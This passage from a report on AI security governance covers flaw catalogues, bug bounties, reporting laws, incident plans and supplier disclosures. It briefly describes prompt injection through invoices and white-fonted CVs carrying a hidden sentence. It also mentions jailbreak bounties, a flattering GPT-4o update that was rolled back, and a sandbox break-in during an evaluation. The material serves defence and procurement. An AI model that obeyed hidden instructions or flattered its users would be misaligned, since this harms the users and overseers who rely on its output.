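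There are good arguments for listing AI flaws too. A shared number lets the finder, the supplier and the buyer confirm that they mean the same flaw. It also credits the finder and leaves a public record, even if the supplier would rather not have one. EchoLeak has a number although customers did not have to install a fix, so the catalogue can include flaws in hosted AI products.

The main argument against giving jailbreaks catalogue entries is that an entry normally names a product, the affected versions and the version that repairs the flaw, and the supplier may have no version that repairs a jailbreak. Thousands of rewordings could each get an entry, which would make the catalogue less useful to people who need to know what to update. One flaw shared by ten models might need ten entries or a new kind of entry. Publishing a method that nobody can yet block also helps attackers.

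OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to technical flaws that outsiders find in its products if the flaws could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software. This kind of test, based on effects, seems sensible for other suppliers too. It would cover an injection that sends out a stranger's e-mails but not a prompt that produces an insult. It would also leave a universal jailbreak for weapons instructions without a public record, so such jailbreaks would need a separate register, perhaps with restricted access.

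### What suppliers pay for in 2026

In the Edinburgh study, 33 bounties published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Google opened a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025. It excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from its developer's intentions), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But much like the policies in the study, it bases rewards on the damage an attack causes: up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

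OpenAI runs two public programmes, one for conventional security and a newer one for safety. In November 2026 OpenAI raised many of the security programme's rewards and added bonuses. The highest base reward, for exceptional findings, is still $100,000, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The safety programme, which began in March 2026, accepts problems that may not count as security flaws, such as an agent that takes harmful actions. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI sometimes holds private competitions for them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the first person to get answers to five dangerous biology questions with a single prompt could win $25,000.

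Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to the company's own set of biology questions. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is open only to applicants it accepts, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has blocked it. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, but keeping a jailbreak secret means that other suppliers with the same weakness may not learn of it unless Anthropic tells them.

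Rewards also attract worthless reports, and language models have made these easy to write. The open-source project curl closed its bounty in January 2026 after receiving seven AI-generated submissions within sixteen hours. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme until at least early 2027, because it was receiving more automated submissions and most were invalid (ITPro, *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, 2026). GitHub split its programme into a public and a private one after it also received many AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026).

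Closing a programme also shuts out people with genuine findings. OpenAI's approach seems better for suppliers that can afford it. The company pays extra for reports that reliably demonstrate the flaw, which careless senders can't easily do, and its engineers use models to reproduce flaws and test repairs.

### Standard reports and legal protection

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a common system for reporting AI flaws that 34 researchers proposed in March 2025. Every report would contain the same information, including the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, for bad output, how often it occurs. Suppliers would pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected and decide how long to keep it secret.

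The group also asked suppliers for a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a researcher who tests a model a thousand times may break both rules. In the Edinburgh study, 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI contained some form of safe harbor, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

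Parts of the proposal now exist, though not always because of it. OpenAI's safety programme pays for some flaws outside conventional security. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exceptions to their terms of service and to support them if a third party makes a claim. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the safe harbor applies only to systems the organisation owns or controls. If the e-mail company adopted it but rented its model from another supplier, a researcher who tested the assistant might still break that supplier's terms.

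The common report is available as a free website called FLARE-AI. It has six required questions and shows others only where relevant, up to about 30 in total. The existing forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Someone who wanted to notify a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms.

Report delivery, the part of the website that would save the most work, isn't finished. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when the website opened in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, the researcher downloads the report and sends it herself. Even when the website delivers a report, somebody still has to negotiate a publication date that ten competing suppliers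 will accept, which was the job of the proposed centre.

### What suppliers must tell the authorities

Reporting to the authorities is compulsory in some cases, and the deadlines are short:

| Law | Who has to report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Makers of connected hardware and software | Vulnerabilities under attack and severe security incidents | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report later |
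| AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
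| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software that connect to a device or network. This includes AI apps that customers install and any part on the supplier's servers that the app needs to work. It generally doesn't include services that customers use only through a browser. Cars and medical devices have their own rules. If the e-mail company sells its assistant as a program for office computers, it has to report, and the model on its servers counts as part of the product.

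The duty begins when the company learns that someone has maliciously exploited a vulnerability. A report from a well-meaning researcher doesn't trigger this duty, so a case like EchoLeak, with no known attacks on customers, wouldn't have to be reported under this rule. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the detailed notification.

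Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The credit company's most likely serious incident is unlawful discrimination. It will be hard to recognise, because no single refusal proves it and the pattern may take months to appear in the lenders' figures. Since the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, this duty should have little practical effect on the company before December 2027.

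The duty for general-purpose models already applies. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, summarised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Under the code, they update the authorities every four weeks after the first report until they have resolved the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. They also have to check news reports and research for incidents they haven't noticed.

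The two American laws apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They target catastrophic risks, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and injures people. None of the fictional suppliers would have to report under them.

### Plans for the first hours

An incident response plan settles in advance which law applies and who may switch off the model, because a 24-hour deadline leaves a supplier no time to work this out. Z.ai, a Chinese model developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it has a named incident commander, staff on duty around the clock and the ability to restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. It also said it had held a full emergency drill in the past year. OpenAI reported that it had rolled back a GPT-4o update because the model had become too flattering.

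Going back to an earlier version of an AI system is risky because it can undo later repairs. If the e-mail company restores its May model to stop a leak, it may bring back an injection flaw it repaired in June. The plan should list, for each stored version, which flaws the company has repaired since. It should also allow smaller steps, such as removing the assistant's permission to send messages while letting it continue to write summaries. Restoring the model doesn't remove false entries from the assistant's memory, so the plan has to cover the memory separately.

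The company also needs evidence that an ordinary plan might not preserve: the exact model version, the system prompt and the documents that the assistant had retrieved. Investigators need these because a later version may answer the same question differently. The plan should also name a contact at the base model's developer and set a test for ending the emergency. If a repaired model resists the attack in all of 1,000 attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. The company can decide more easily before an incident than during one whether that rate is low enough.

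In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on first. Sharing information about incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI. Plans for responding to incidents came third in value for money but weren't among the ten most important priorities. Some of the study's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. The examples they disclose include red teaming and audits but not shared response plans.

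The study recommends plans that suit AI's complicated supply chains, and common terms so that companies can understand one another's reports. The leak through the invoice shows why both are necessary. The e-mail company can see the stolen messages, the model's developer can change the weights, and the cloud company may have the only complete logs. Even if each company has an excellent plan, they could lose the first day finding out who has to call whom.

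## What a buyer can find out from a supplier

A buyer must judge a supplier's security before signing a contract, when it still knows little about the product. Some suppliers publish information about their risks and defences. Otherwise, the buyer has to ask and decide how much to trust the answers.

### What large companies acknowledge in public

In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues, most of them at MIT's FutureTech research group, searched the public documents of 200 large companies for passages about 24 kinds of AI risk. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and drew another 100 at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A program used 165 search terms to pick out passages, a language model sorted them by risk, and a person checked the result for each company. The researchers also invited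 178 of the companies to send corrections, and 16 replied.

Of the 100 largest companies, 15 acknowledged security vulnerabilities in AI systems as a risk. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate is 2.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.4 per cent. Each randomly drawn company counts as nine, so the estimated 24 companies in 1,000 are the 15 from the top group plus one drawn company counted nine times. If one more drawn company had acknowledged the risk, the estimate would have been 3.3 per cent. The share is clearly low, but the estimate depends on too few companies to be accurate to a decimal place.

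Of the top 100 companies, 35 acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, more than twice as many as mentioned AI security flaws. Large companies therefore seem more willing to warn about attacks made with AI than about attacks on AI. Even in sectors that a panel of experts had judged extremely vulnerable to AI security flaws, only 26 per cent of the top companies mentioned them.

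Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks. Only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging a risk. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each measure to a risk but gave up because the companies rarely provided enough detail. A buyer who reads that a company "keeps people involved in important decisions", for instance, can't tell whether this is meant to stop discrimination, planted instructions or ordinary mistakes.

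If a company doesn't mention AI security in these documents, a buyer has reason to ask about it, but the omission doesn't prove neglect. The company may protect its systems well and tell only its customers. The researchers also left out technical manuals and model cards, which describe individual models and often contain security tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing from the sample because their shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Most of the 200 companies sampled mainly use AI rather than develop it, and only 15 develop general-purpose models. A company that does mention AI security may have copied a paragraph about it into its annual report and done nothing else.

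### The Hiroshima questionnaire

Some suppliers publicly answer a standard set of questions. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, introduced a questionnaire based on the code, and it publishes the answers on its website.

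The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asked suppliers how they identify "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse", with an empty box for the reply. It also asked how often they review their security and whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats. At the end, suppliers ticked a box to confirm that their answers were truthful to the best of their knowledge.

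About two dozen organisations reported in the first round. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, larger companies often wrote about risks to society as a whole, and smaller ones about risks in their own industry. Firms that sell to consumers often published detailed reports, while those that sell to other businesses often shared such details only with clients. Saeri and colleagues cite reviewers who found the answers general, uneven in scope, and hard to compare or verify.

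An open text box lets suppliers choose how much detail to give. One supplier can write that it "conducts regular adversarial testing", and another can name the testers, the model version and the number of successful attacks. Both have answered the question, but only the second has given a buyer anything to check. The rules also discourage detail. The OECD tells participants in its 2026 pilot to leave out confidential information, and estimates that the whole questionnaire takes three to four hours (*Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*).

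On 28 May 2026, the OECD released a revised version of its reporting framework, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. The question about vulnerabilities and misuse is now a list of 17 practices to tick, plus a field for others. The practices include red teaming by the supplier's own staff and by independent outsiders, automatic monitoring, and checks on what happens when several AI agents interact. The form now distinguishes between developers of models, developers of applications and organisations that use them. More than 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had pledged to complete it by the launch (OECD (2026)).

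Ticked boxes are easier to compare than written answers, but they don't show how much work the supplier has done. A supplier can tick "internal red teaming" whether two engineers attacked the product for an afternoon or a team of ten did so for three months. The most useful answers are those a buyer can test from outside. On the form, the supplier gives the web address where people can report a flaw, and details of any reward programme. A buyer can open the page and see whether it covers AI flaws, which most of the policies in the Edinburgh study didn't mention. If a supplier ticks independent red teaming, the buyer can ask who did it and request a summary.

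Another new list covers the security of the tests themselves, including whether the supplier isolates its test systems and restricts their access to the internet. A tick shows only that some restriction exists. After the break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, a buyer should also ask who has tried to get past the restriction.

Saeri and colleagues point out that, even after the revision, suppliers don't have to state which risks they face or which measure addresses which risk. A supplier could therefore complete the form without naming any vulnerability in its product.

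### Questions about a system built on someone else's model

Much more detailed questions come from Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Researchers in Pisa worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned seven articles and one annex of the AI Act into 488 questions for suppliers of recruitment systems, which the Act classes as high-risk.

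The system in the study is a model design, and nobody has tested the questions with users yet. It reads CVs and job descriptions, scores how well each applicant fits the job and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. A language model from another company does the reading and scoring. The system's supplier doesn't train this model further but is still legally responsible for the finished product.

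Twenty-one of the questions concern Article 15(5), the paragraph on attacks. About 15 of these mainly concern the supplier's own work, such as which attackers it expects, who can change the system, how often it runs attack tests and which logs it keeps after an incident. The count of 15 is this report's, since the study doesn't sort the questions by who can answer them.

The supplier can find out a lot without the developer's help. One question is about white-fonting, in which an applicant adds white text to a white page so that the software reads it but a recruiter doesn't see it. The supplier can take 200 ordinary CVs, add a hidden sentence such as "this candidate meets every requirement" to a copy of each, and compare the scores. If the copies score higher, the product is vulnerable to white-fonting, whatever the developer says about its model. The supplier can then remove text that a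 human reader couldn't see before the software scores the CVs, and run the test again.

The other six questions depend at least partly on the developer:

| Subject | What the supplier can establish | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of outside components | Whether a downloaded file has changed | How the developer checked its training data for poisoning |
| Updates to the model | Which version it tested, and when | Whether a hosted model will change, and when |
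| Resistance to adversarial examples | How it cleans CVs before the model reads them | How the developer trained the model to resist attacks |
| Model flaws | What its own tests found | Which tests the model failed before release |
| Confidentiality attacks | Who can see the CVs and the logs | Whether the training data contained personal information that the model may reveal |
| Vulnerabilities of the outside model | What its contract requires the developer to disclose | Which vulnerabilities the developer knows about |

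The AI Act gives the supplier only part of this information. Developers of general-purpose models have to prepare detailed technical documentation on the training process and the reasons for important design choices, but only for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter version with general information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. The developer may also protect trade secrets. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models contains a standard form for the documentation, but Punzi and colleagues conclude that it largely follows the same division, so suppliers still lack part of the information.

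Article 25(4) calls for a written agreement in which the developer promises the information and technical access that the supplier needs. The AI Office can recommend standard terms for such agreements but, according to the study, hasn't published any yet. Until it does, a small supplier has to negotiate with a company that has far more money, expertise and bargaining power. If the developer refuses, the supplier can switch to a model with published weights and run more tests itself, but it still won't learn much about the training data.

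A buyer shouldn't send every supplier all 488 questions. At 20 minutes each, they would take one person about four weeks, and the researchers wrote them mainly to help suppliers gather their own evidence. Some are also too easy to answer with "yes". For example, any supplier will say it has controls against unauthorised access. A buyer learns more by asking who last used the access rights to change the model, and whether the supplier can show the record.

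### What makes an answer useful

Governments have begun to help buyers get this information. The Australian guidance on AI supply chains tells organisations to demand a bill of materials, which they can search the next time a package is compromised. Punzi and colleagues mention British government guidance from 2024 on recruitment systems, which describes ways to assess such a product, including measured results and the supplier's procedures for managing risk. The buyer can later compare those results with its own tests. Punzi and colleagues also mention model clauses, drafted in 2023 with the European Commission's support, that public bodies can include in their contracts for AI and later enforce.

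Suppose a tax consultancy with 60 employees is considering the e-mail assistant and asks how the supplier protects its training data against manipulation. A weak answer would be: "We use only high-quality data from trusted sources and follow industry best practice." This may be true, but the consultancy can't check it, and user reports are hardly a trusted source.

In a strong answer, the supplier would describe its data and say what it doesn't know. It might write that it fine-tuned the assistant on its own e-mails and trains the spam filter partly on user reports, using only those from accounts with several months of normal use. It might add that before each release it puts 500 false reports into a copy of the data, retrains the filter and checks that the filter still catches at least 97 per cent of a fixed set of known spam, and that the filter caught 97.6 per cent in the latest test.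 It might also say that it hasn't seen most of the base model's training data, so it scanned that model for backdoors and found none.

The evidence for this answer would be the test report, with the date and version of the filter, and the records of where each batch of data came from. The consultancy should choose which batches to see, because a supplier will pick the ones with good records. If a tenth of all batches had no proper record, there would be only about a 12 per cent chance that 20 batches picked at random all had proper records.

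The consultancy also asks how the supplier notices that a customer is using the assistant for fraud. "Our terms of use prohibit illegal activity, and we monitor our service around the clock" is a weak answer because it omits what the supplier looks for and what happens when it finds something.

In a strong answer, the supplier explains that it looks for unusual numbers of payment reminders and for links between accounts, and that an employee reviews each alarm before closing an account. It reports that in the past quarter it had 140 alarms, reviewed half of them within four hours, closed 22 accounts and reopened three of those after a complaint. It also says which messages its employees can read during a review, because the consultancy's e-mails contain clients' tax records.

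A case log without customers' names would support these figures, but it covers only the misuse that the supplier noticed. Twenty-two closed accounts could mean that there is little fraud or that the supplier misses most of it. In a better test, somebody opens an account with the management's agreement but without the monitoring staff's knowledge, and requests 400 payment reminders to invented people in one night. If nobody reacts within a week, the monitoring doesn't work as described.

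The consultancy should put the most important answers into the contract. It can require the supplier to give notice before replacing the base model, report incidents within a fixed time, keep the logs an investigation would need, and allow agreed tests. The value of these terms depends on what the supplier is able to do. The e-mail company downloaded its base model and may have nothing from the developer except a licence. Even if it promises to report every known flaw in the model, it can report only those it hears about. The contract should therefore require the supplier to follow the developer's security announcements and run its own tests at fixed intervals.

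### What a supplier may reasonably keep secret

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold details such as the credit company's threshold for couriers. A precise description of a defence can help an attacker get past it, and a competitor could copy a method that took years to develop.

Neither reason justifies saying nothing. Saeri and colleagues note that a company can acknowledge AI security vulnerabilities as a relevant risk without describing its defences. The security argument is also weaker for products anyone can buy. Attackers can subscribe to the e-mail assistant and test attacks on it, so its supplier gains little by hiding from buyers that the filter misses some injections. The credit company has more reason to keep its threshold secret, because an outsider would need months and many accomplices to discover it by trial and error.

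The supplier can offer a confidential review of details that should stay secret. The buyer signs a non-disclosure agreement, and its expert reads the full test report at the supplier's office without taking a copy. A large bank can do this, but a consultancy with 60 employees probably has no such expert. A supplier with 3,000 customers also can't show all of them its internal files and expect the contents to stay secret.

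An independent audit solves part of this problem, because one person sees the details on behalf of many buyers. The credit company's twelve lenders could choose an auditor together and split the fee, so a €60,000 audit would cost each of them €5,000. The auditor learns the counting rule and the threshold, tries to shift the estimate with invented borrowers, and tells the lenders whether the attempt worked, without disclosing the threshold. The AI Act doesn't require an outside assessment of a credit-scoring system, so the lenders will get one only if they ask for it.

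A buyer should find out who chose and paid the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the supplier for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The buyer should also read the scope of the audit before its conclusion, since a finding of "no critical vulnerabilities" is worth little if the auditor examined only the website and not the model. A useful report states the version tested, the date, the attacks tried, how much the testers knew about the defences, and the problems that remain.

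A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows that the supplier has a system for managing AI risks, but not how the product performs under attack. The standard also requires a statement that lists every control and justifies including or excluding it (Saeri and colleagues). This statement is worth requesting because a buyer can see, for example, why the supplier considered a control on training data unnecessary.

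An audit also goes out of date. The credit company retrains its model every month, so a report from March covers a model that is no longer in use in April. The lenders can't pay for twelve audits a year, but they can have the auditor check the automatic test once and then ask the company for the test result every month. They should get another audit if the company changes how the model learns or adds a new source of data.

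Even a good auditor can't fully check the e-mail assistant's base model unless the model's developer gives access to its files. Without that access, the tax consultancy has to treat the model's training data as unknown. It can still buy the assistant if an employee approves every outgoing message and the assistant can't open the folders with the clients' bank details.
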